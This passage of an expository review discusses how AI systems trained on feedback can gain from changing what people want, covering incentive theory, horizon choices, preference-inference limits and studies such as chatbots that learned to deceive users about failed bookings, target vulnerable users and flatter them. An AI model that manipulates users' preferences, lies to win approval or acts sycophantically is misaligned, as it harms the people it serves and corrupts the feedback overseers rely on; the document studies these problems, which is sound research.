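The theorem states that real-time reward then creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough.

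The proof is similar to the calculation for Bob. The agent needs a finite number of steps to reach the right state and take the influencing action. Any reward it loses in that time is a fixed amount, so the loss per step approaches zero as the horizon h grows. The policy's long-run average reward per step therefore equals its average after the switch. Since this average is more than ε above the alternative's, the policy's lead in total reward exceeds εh once h is large enough. A finite model has finitely many non-influencing policies, so at some horizon the influencing policy earns more total reward than any of them.

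The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because his conversion is reversible. But the system can keep him converted by continuing to show him the content, and the arithmetic gives the same result.

The theorem's condition depends only on how high the scores are. A pupil who comes to love mathematics and scores lessons higher than before could satisfy it, and so could a user who becomes angrier and clicks more. The condition fails if serving the person's present preferences is already as rewarding for the agent as serving the alternative ones, which is unlikely when the person could come to want many different things.

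The theorem also adds up rewards without discounting them. Many reinforcement learning systems multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, which limits the total reward an agent can gain from influence. Carroll and colleagues do not work through this case, but the calculation for Bob is simple. With an unlimited horizon, all the later gains together are worth 90γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss of 110 only if γ is above 0.55. At γ = 0.99 the gains are worth 8,910, so an objection of −100 is far too weak to protect Bob, though a strong enough one still could.

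An agent can even gain by influencing someone who would object both before and after being influenced. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and returns to the original preferences if the agent stops. Inaction scores 5 points higher under both reward functions, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. Yet over three steps, doing nothing gives a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

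The agent gains here because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything. This gain benefits the person only if a score of 25 from one version of them means more than a 5 from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

### Why a short horizon is not safe either

Long horizons let an agent gain from influencing people, so an obvious remedy is to shorten them, which works for some kinds of influence. If convincing someone of a belief takes N steps, an agent with a training horizon shorter than N can't finish, so it can't learn that it would gain from convincing them. A short horizon can also leave an agent enough time to influence someone but not enough to gain from it. For example, the system can convert Bob in one step but needs three to gain from doing so.

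But a short horizon can also leave out the costs of influence. In the clickbait example, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait for a user who trusts its recommendations. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards.

Suppose a trusting user scores news at 2 and clickbait at 3, and a disillusioned user scores everything at 0. With a one-step horizon, the recommender chooses clickbait. With a two-step horizon, it starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 5, while starting with clickbait disillusions the user and earns only 3. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues, its test succeeded.

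In this example the two-step recommender still ends with clickbait, because no later reward depends on the user's trust. If the system keeps running and makes a new two-step plan before every choice, it never shows clickbait, because each plan leaves clickbait for the second step and the system carries out only the first. Replanning also protects Bob if the system plans only two steps ahead. Each time, it compares 20 with 0 and does not convert him, however long it runs. If it plans three steps ahead, it converts him immediately.

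Designers can't set a separate horizon for each kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon also lets the recommender learn to make users addicted.

Even for a single kind of influence, there may be no horizon beyond which the agent always gains. In one constructed example, influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps, but the agent gains from it only once the horizon reaches six. At sixteen the agent no longer gains, because the changed person's scores fall by one point at every step. In another example, which is admittedly contrived, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

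The most extreme remedy is a horizon of one step, usually called myopia. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents without teaching them to exploit their reward over many steps, defines myopic optimisation as considering only the reward for the next action, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The person's later scores then don't count, so a myopic system gains nothing by converting Bob. But some influence increases the reward immediately, as the clickbait example shows. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can also influence a user within a single step, by inferring what the user thinks and tailoring its answer to win approval.

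It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016, compares only the options for its next recommendation. But its predictions depend on what usually happens afterwards, including what the system itself recommends later. If the developers repeatedly deploy the system, collect data on the resulting sessions and retrain the predictor on that data, each round improves the system's choices based on their long-run results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

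Real recommenders make imperfect predictions, their users also change for other reasons, and platforms often rearrange the results to add variety. Nobody had studied how much these factors weaken the effect when the paper came out.

The method in *MONA* also gives a one-step agent information about the long run, but it does so through approval. The reward for an action reflects a judgement about where the action is likely to lead and, by design, excludes feedback on what happened later. In the watch-time recommender, that feedback reintroduces the long horizon.

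### Changing someone as a side effect

An agent gains by converting Bob because of what he wants afterwards. An agent can also change what someone wants while pursuing something else. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example, which they call the writer's curse, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

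If the assistant scores every step by Derek's initial wish, its best policy is to encourage him to become a poet and to keep encouraging him forever. Derek's preferences change, and he now scores each step of his life as a poet at −10, but the assistant's total is the same as it would be if he loved the work.

In the causal diagram, one path runs from the assistant's action through Derek's career to the reward. Another arrow runs from the action to his later preference, but no path leads from that preference to the reward, so the assistant has no control incentive on it by the path criterion. The assistant does have an influence incentive, because every optimal policy makes Derek's preferences evolve differently than they would under inaction.

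*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the same test in ordinary language: if the agent could choose its effect on this variable alone, would the choice affect its utility? For Derek's later preference, it wouldn't. The paper also proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from the decision through the outcome to utility. By that definition, the assistant makes Derek a poet intentionally but changes his preferences unintentionally.

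In another example, from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that judges outcomes by his initial target can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, so the score measured against his initial target rises from −1 to 0. But Charlie now scores his situation at −5, because he is missing his new target and is anxious about it.

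The paper presents this as another illustration of Derek's problem, and describes it as somewhat implausible. However, it differs from Derek's case under the path criterion. Charlie drinks more because his target has changed, so the path runs from the assistant's action through his preference and the amount he drinks to the reward. The assistant improves its score by changing his preference, so there is a control incentive. This is the problem of preferences that aren't private to the agent, which also affected the frozen design when Alice ordered her own meals.

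A system can also have a control incentive without an influence incentive. In Bob's case, with two steps and real-time reward, the best plan is to do nothing twice, for a total of 20. This plan leaves Bob's preference as it is, so the system has no influence incentive. It still has a control incentive on his preference at step 2, as Everitt and colleagues define the term, because its actions can change that preference, which in turn affects its total. If Bob were a believer by step 2 and the system still did nothing, he would score that step at −100, and the total would be 10 − 100 = −90.

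Applying both definitions to all these cases gives the following results:

| Case | Control incentive on later preferences | Influence incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, real-time reward, two steps | Yes | No |
| Bob, real-time reward, three steps | Yes | Yes |
| Bob, with his unconverted preference scoring every step | No | No |
| Derek, with his initial wish scoring every step | No | Yes |
| Charlie, with his initial target scoring every step | Yes | Yes |

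The control incentive corrected an older idea, the "intervention incentive", to which Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). An intervention incentive exists whenever an agent would gain from being able to set a variable however it liked. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though it has no way of doing so. The control incentive covers only what an agent can affect, so it is a better guide to what the agent will pursue.

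Carroll and colleagues chose the broader influence incentive to cover side effects like the change in Derek. They imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing anyone's preferences, but its random recommendations might still change them. Researchers working on removing control incentives have generally assumed that accidental effects like this are milder than the ones an agent gains from. Farquhar and colleagues turned that assumption into a formal condition, which their own simulated recommender did not appear to satisfy.

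The broad definition covers too much. Almost any product that people use every day will change what they want, compared with a world where the product does nothing. An influence incentive by itself is therefore weak evidence of danger. A control incentive seems more worrying when the agent does best by changing the person, because a more capable agent would probably find more effective ways to do it.

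### Why adding θ to the state doesn't settle the matter

One might object that an ordinary MDP is enough. A designer could add the person's preference to the state, making each state a pair (s, θ), and then write a single reward function.

As with the chain of preference nodes, the designer still has to choose which preference to score with, since each transition now contains both the one before and the one after. Using the earlier one, which seems natural, is the same as real-time reward, and over three steps it leads the system to convert Bob. The designer could instead write a reward function that always applies unconverted Bob's scores, whatever the value of θ in the state. This is also an ordinary MDP, but in it the system leaves Bob alone.

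Carroll and colleagues generalize this point in Theorem 2. Let ξ be the complete record of what happens, including every state, preference and action, and let U(ξ) be any rule that assigns a number to that record. They prove that for any DR-MDP and any U, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies.

The construction expands the state to contain the entire history so far. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when the state contains the complete history and the reward function can return U(ξ). Some objectives don't need the full history. For real-time reward, adding the current preference to the state is enough.

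The theorem's construction requires choosing U first, so it doesn't make the DR-MDP unnecessary. If U is the real-time total, showing Bob conspiracy content three times gives a final reward of 100, and doing nothing gives 30. If U is instead the total scored by Bob as he was before conversion, the same two histories give −300 and 30. Each choice of U produces an MDP with a correct solution, but the two solutions are opposites.

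The rest of the DR-MDP may not determine U either. The same scores and transitions also fit a story about a personal trainer, and the change in that story seems much easier to welcome than Bob's.

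## What separates corrupted feedback from changed values?

In the other story, an AI personal trainer can either nudge its client, Diana, to work out or leave her alone while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but a workout energises her, and she then wants to be nudged even when she is tired again. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same scores and transitions as Bob's, so any objective that uses only those will treat the two alike. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but Bob's system should leave him alone needs a reason from outside the model.

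One such reason might be that Diana's later scores reflect something she has come to value, while Bob's rest on false beliefs the system gave him. On that account, the system corrupted Bob's feedback, whereas the trainer changed Diana's values. A designer can use this distinction only if they can tell which has happened.

### Five places where influence can land

Ruth lives alone and tries a companion app, a chatbot for friendly conversation. She rates it 2 out of 10 in the first week and 8 three months later. Its developers trained it to get high ratings, and it could have raised hers in at least five ways. In the table, A is the app's action, F is Ruth's feedback, b is her beliefs, v is a passing state such as mood or hunger, d is a derived preference and θ is an underlying one.

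| Where the influence lands | Path | Example | Link between preference and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | A → F | The rating screen fills in an 8, and Ruth doesn't notice | Cut |
| What she believes she is rating | A → b → F | The app lets her think that a person writes its messages | Distorted, because she is rating something that doesn't exist |
| A passing state | A → v → F | The app asks for a rating just after cheering her up | Mixed with her mood |
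| A derived preference | A → b → d → F | The app persuades her that chatting before bed helps her sleep | Intact, but dependent on the belief |
| An underlying preference | A → θ → F | She comes to like company that asks nothing of her | Intact |

A derived preference depends on beliefs about what something will lead to. Ruth wants the bedtime chat because she wants to sleep and thinks it will help. Dietrich and List (2010) explain in *Where do preferences come from?* that standard rational choice theory lets only derived preferences change, when a person learns more about the likely outcomes. The theory treats fundamental preferences, which rank fully specified outcomes, as fixed.

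In the first three rows, the app corrupts the feedback, so its developers would be wrong to conclude from the 8 that Ruth now values the app that much. In the last row, that conclusion would be right because her preference has changed and the rating still reflects it.

The fourth row is awkward because teaching Ruth something true and lying to her follow the same arrows. If chatting before bed does help her sleep, her 8 is well founded. If it doesn't, she sincerely wants something that won't help her sleep. The two cases differ in whether her belief is true, which the arrows don't show.

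Paths can also combine. Ruth might have kept talking to the app only because she thought it was human, and grown fond of it along the way. The path is then A → b → θ → F, and the change in her values is real even though it began with a deception.

Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences as separate variables, though they allow that each may affect the other and that the system can observe neither. They also separate the agent's action from the "interaction structure", meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for feedback. The designers choose this structure, which would include the rating screen that fills in an 8, so retraining the chatbot wouldn't change that screen.

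### Three checks on Ruth's rating

The developers could explain to Ruth that no person writes the messages and that a timer sends the one saying "I missed you", then ask her for a new rating. If her rating falls back to 2, the higher rating depended on a misunderstanding. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar idea for an agent's objective, which could score each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

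If Ruth's rating stays at 8, a false belief isn't sustaining it now, although one may have caused it. There is also no neutral way to tell someone the facts. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two are equivalent. The developers might lower Ruth's rating with one accurate description of the app and keep it high with another.

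They could also wait. If Ruth was in a good mood when she gave the 8, a month without the app should remove the effect. But a false belief can last as long as nobody corrects it, and a genuine interest in chess may fade in someone who stops playing. Waiting also fails to separate Bob from Diana, the two people it is most important to tell apart. Bob returns to his original outlook after one step in which the system does nothing, and Diana becomes tired again just as quickly, so both changes look temporary.

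Finally, they could ask whether she disowns the rating. Ruth might say that she was just lonely, or that the 8 is what she really thinks. This test has the advantage of relying on her judgement instead of theirs, but people can disown wants they really have. A man trying to quit smoking may disown his craving, yet he reports it accurately when he says he wants a cigarette.

The app may also have changed the standards by which Ruth judges herself. Converted Bob would presumably stand by his conversion. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* describes the same difficulty in economics: if an economy influences people's preferences, then a measuring rod made from those preferences is no longer independent of the economy it measures. (Whether a person's endorsement makes a change acceptable is a further question.)

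Here is how the checks would probably come out for several explanations of the 8:

| What raised the rating | Does it fall when she learns the facts? | Does it fall after a month's break? | Does she disown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief that a person writes the messages | Yes | No | Yes, once she knows |
| A good mood that evening | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A craving for the app | No | Perhaps | Probably |
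| A true belief that the chats help her sleep | No | No | No |
| A new liking for undemanding company | No | No | No |

The checks are fairly good at catching lies and moods, but they can't distinguish the derived preference from the underlying one in the last two rows. To tell them apart, the developers would have to ask how she would rate the app if it stopped helping her sleep.

### Why the rating may not settle it

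Write r for Ruth's rating, w for what she would give the app if she were calm and well informed, and e for the error that beliefs, mood or the rating screen add:

r = w + e

A rating of 8 could come from an old value (w = 2) plus a new bias (e = 6), a new value (w = 8) with no bias (e = 0), or anything in between. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because each one has its own unknown w and e.

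Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. If π is the person's policy, a pair is compatible with the evidence when

p(R) = π

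Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove it, they choose a planner that outputs π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They measure the agent's error by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable total under the true reward function. They show that whatever the agent does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

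The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some absurd accounts of a person are about as simple as any account can be. Applied to Ruth, three of these are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply outputs what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
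- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Applying p to R reproduces her behaviour for every compatible pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to a description of that behaviour.

A believable account must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is a conjecture backed by qualitative arguments. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language in which the true account is very short.

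Simplicity can't even determine whether Ruth likes or hates company. For any planner p and reward function R, one can reverse the sign of R and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but in it Ruth hates company and consistently fails to avoid it.

One could fairly object that nobody would believe this about Ruth, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They note that people often reach similar judgements about each other's motives, and take this as evidence that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data. That hope seems reasonable for ruling out the absurd accounts, but the assumptions help less with the rating, because "she is hooked on the app" and "she has come to like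 it" are both ordinary explanations.

The three checks don't get around the theorem either, because the behaviour that the observer already knows includes what Ruth would say after hearing the facts or after a month's break. The checks work by adding sensible assumptions, not observations: that informed ratings are better evidence than uninformed ones, that lasting wants count for more than brief ones, and that considered judgements count for more than impulses.

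Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to manipulation. They imagine an agent that can override a person's policy, so that the person acts as if maximising a different reward function. The new behaviour is equally consistent with a rational person who has new preferences and a person whose preferences are unchanged but who no longer acts on them. They say that an agent overrides a reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret under that function.

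For example, suppose Ruth's original values score an evening with friends at 7 and an evening with the app at 2, and she now spends every evening with the app. If those are still her values, she loses 5 points an evening, and the app has overridden her. If her values have changed and now score the app at 8 and her friends at 7, she loses nothing. The definition captures the difference well, but no one can apply it until someone has chosen between the two reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is also very broad, since an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

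An agent that is unsure which account is right may still influence the person. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and Ruth's evenings average 4 by her original values, which are hard to satisfy. The app could make her easy to please, so that her evenings would score 10 by her new values and 3 by her old ones. Even if the app assigns only a 20% probability to the new values being really hers, the expected score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 if it changes her, compared with 4 if it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general form of this calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager.

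They do suggest that we could get more evidence by looking at how a person reaches a decision. A poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. Either way she calls, but she gets there by different steps. If she were a program, we could read those steps, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. Doing this for Ruth would require a way to interpret her brain.

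### Whether underlying preferences change at all

One response is to deny that the case in the last row of the first table ever happens. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices (understood very broadly) or incomes.

Their main example is someone who listens to good music and comes to want more of it. What the listener ultimately wants is music appreciation, which takes both time and skill to produce. In their notation, appreciation at time j is

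Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

where tⱼ is time spent listening and Sⱼ is a stock of "music capital" that grows with past appreciation. As the stock grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so appreciation becomes cheaper and the listener consumes more of it. The taste for it never changes.

The same explanation works for Ruth. Suppose an hour with the app gave her one unit of companionship in the first week and gives her four now, because she has learned how to talk to it and it has learned about her life. A unit that took her 60 minutes now takes 15. She can rate the app much higher while wanting companionship as much as before.

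Harmful addiction reverses this. Past use of heroin lowers how much euphoria a given dose produces. If people want nearly as much euphoria whatever it costs them, they take more heroin even as their euphoria declines. Advertising works by making consumers believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product gives them more of what they already want.

Stigler and Becker offer stable tastes as a working hypothesis, which they say can't be proved directly and which economists should judge by its usefulness. If the hypothesis is true, telling Ruth the facts is almost the only check the developers need, since any influence on her sincere ratings comes through her beliefs, skills or costs. But an economist who can always add another unseen stock of capital can describe almost any apparent change in taste this way, so the description tells us little about what changed in Ruth.

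They could reply that "her tastes changed" explains even less, while their approach predicts, for instance, that a permanent change in the environment will alter young people's behaviour more than old people's, because the young have more years to benefit from new skills. This is a good reason for economists to look for costs and skills first, but it gives a designer little reason to assume that an app can't change what its users value. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics, which has largely ignored the problems it creates for explanation and prescription.

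Dietrich and List think that preferences can change even when a person learns nothing new. In their model, a person judges options only by the properties that are "motivationally salient" at the time. The person's ranking of combinations of properties, which they call a weighing relation, stays fixed. The person weakly prefers x to y when the combination of salient properties that x has ranks at least as high as the combination that y has.

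Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet (S), healthy (H), both or neither. The weighing relation is

{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅

When both properties are salient, the person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, the preference reverses. In both cases, the person knows the same facts about the cakes and has the same weighing relation.

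Dietrich and List give several reasons to doubt that this can be redescribed as learning. Someone who only learns should gradually rule possibilities out, so it is hard to explain a person who keeps switching back and forth. Learning also can't easily explain a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside, since he wouldn't discover anything new about wine by going in. Their related paper, *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), attributes such changes to experience or psychological change.

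This gives the app another way to raise its rating. In the first week, Ruth was struck that the app wasn't a person. If it keeps reminding her that it is always available and never impatient, she may rate it 8 without believing anything false. Telling her the facts wouldn't necessarily change the rating, because she already knows them.

Dietrich and List offer two readings of their model, which differ on whether the app has changed her values or distorted her view. In the first, her preferences have changed. In the second, her preferences over options as she perceives them are stable, but her perception has changed. Both readings predict the same choices, and Dietrich and List say we may have to turn to psychology to decide between them.

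In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property count. He imagines someone who chooses coffee over tea when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is the only salient property predicts this choice just as well as one based on taste. Dietrich and List answer the general worry by saying that the model becomes testable once researchers add a hypothesis about which situations make which properties salient. Researchers could test the cup example by swapping the colours. In Ruth's case, the developers could change what the app draws attention to and see whether her rating changes too. That would show only what changed the rating, not whether the earlier or later focus was the right one.

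### Whether there is a fact to corrupt

Carroll and colleagues avoid sorting these changes by including them all in the "cognitive state" θ. They argue that recovering a person's "true reward function" would require either a learning method that corrects for every bias or a person who gives feedback without any. They consider both unrealistic. Current methods can wrongly conclude that people prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. As for a person without biases, they cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, who held that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

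The obvious problem is that Ruth gets the same θ whether the app lied to her or she came to enjoy undemanding company. If the app lied, an agent that serves her current θ is serving the result of that lie. Carroll and colleagues could answer that their framework can be improved, because anything a better learning method separates from preferences can be left out of θ. They also point out that even if beliefs were separated out, the designer would still need an objective that gives the agent no reason to deceive.

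That is a fair description of what current methods can learn from feedback, but developers often know more than the feedback contains. If the app told Ruth that a person was writing to her, the developers can find that message in its logs, and they don't need a theory of her true preferences to know it was false. Including everything in θ makes most sense for changes like a shift in mood or attention, where there may be no such record.

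A more radical view is that Ruth had no settled preference about the app before she rated it. Kanwal and Tran draw on a large body of decision research which holds that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up. People may express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. The order of survey questions also affects their answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference influences how it forms. Her first rating of 2 would then be partly a product of the rating screen, and it would make little sense to say the app corrupted the preference behind it.

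This goes too far as a claim about everything people want. A screen that records an 8 when Ruth pressed 2 has corrupted her feedback, however she arrived at the 2. And if there were never anything to corrupt, developers could excuse almost any influence by saying they were helping users construct their preferences. Kanwal and Tran don't accept that conclusion. They hold designers responsible for the interactions in which preferences form, as well as for the results. Their model also keeps θ as a hidden variable that the system has to infer from what people do and say, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no preferences until someone asks.

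The view is more convincing about some of Ruth's preferences than others. When she gave her first rating, she had known the app for less than a week and may never have used anything like it, so the 2 could have been little more than a guess. But she had been seeing her friends for years, so if she stops wanting to see them, the developers can't dismiss the change by saying that she never had a preference.

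## Have trained systems been shown to change what people want?

Ruth is an invented example, and showing that a real product had done the same to a real person would require establishing three claims: that the product changed her, that its training rewarded it for changing her, and that the change reached her values and not just her mood, beliefs or ratings. Researchers now have good evidence for the first claim. They have shown the second mostly in simulations with users they wrote themselves, and almost nobody has tested the third.

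### Simulated readers

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it, and they study what makes a learner start to do so.

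In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and with a standard training method it almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward, but in large populations they often cooperated, because cooperators scored better over time and were copied. Q-learning with a one-step horizon failed this test for short-sighted behavior in three of five runs, even without population-based training.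 Setting the horizon to one step may therefore not produce a short-sighted system.

Their second experiment is a toy news site with several types of reader, each with its own interests and loyalty to the site. When the recommender puts an article at the top for one type, that type becomes more interested in the topic, and its loyalty changes according to how interested it already was. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and moved readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and the site typically ended up with a single type. Among predictors with accuracy below 60%, however, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

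Krueger and colleagues stress that interests shift in this environment by construction. They found that a new training method can increase the shift even though the performance measure stays the same. Part of the effect isn't preference change, because if moderate readers leave, the average reader becomes more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Real audience figures have the same ambiguity.

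Kasirzadeh and Evans coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of its users' opinions to raise long-term engagement. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user is modeled as three probabilities, one for clicking on each type of article. A "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other types. The simulation includes one kind of influence, loosely based on studies of social media users. Showing partisans articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75.

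The recommender trained with Q-learning learned to do this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user couldn't be polarised, and the recommender just showed them centrist articles.

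This could increase total clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles take the strong left user to the maximum. Showing them reduces expected clicks by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, but 15 left-wing articles afterwards get 11.25 clicks instead of 6.

However, a crude alternative performed about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though it offered little advantage. The result could equally be good news for designers, who in this case could have ruled out the manipulation with almost no loss in performance.

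These simulations establish the second claim, but only for simulated people. The third is true by definition, because a simulated user has no beliefs or moods that the system could change instead of preferences.

### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. They repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and retrained it on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

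The chatbot learned to influence different things in different settings. Some simulated users told it that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them, but they had wanted to do it from the start. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, which raised its rating by giving the user a false belief, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

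Only the third setting resembles Bob's conversion. An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it enjoy it, and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In this setting, it changed what users did and was rewarded afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

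When only 2% of users were open to manipulation and rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

The experiment involved no real users, but this matters less given the 2% result, which requires only that a few people would give such feedback. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced about as much harm as training over one or two, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that long horizons make influence worse.

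A deployed product came closer to this in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

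This shows that training on real users' approval can push a real assistant towards pleasing them, although OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the ratings signal alone. OpenAI also reported no measurement of whether the model changed what anyone wanted, so this doesn't show that it did. People may have liked being flattered long before the update.

### Experiments with real feeds

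The simulations suggest that engagement-driven feeds could polarise their readers. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested real feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some of them saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation and knowledge didn't change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

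These null results come from large, careful studies of people who stopped using an algorithmic feed for a few months after years of use. Starting to use one may have a different effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching in both directions with nearly 5,000 US users over seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on several current issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

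A more targeted change did affect feelings towards the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Those feelings shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

So feeds can change political attitudes, at least a little and in some conditions. They also come closest to meeting the second claim in real life, because platforms train them on engagement. But none of the four experiments tested whether the changed opinions raised engagement. X's algorithm might promote conservative posts because people who already like them click on them, and change everyone else's opinions as a side effect, much as Derek's assistant changed Derek.

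### Persuasion, flattery and reported values

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on conversation. In three studies, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's agreement by 11.8 percentage points relative to a control group. In the study with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

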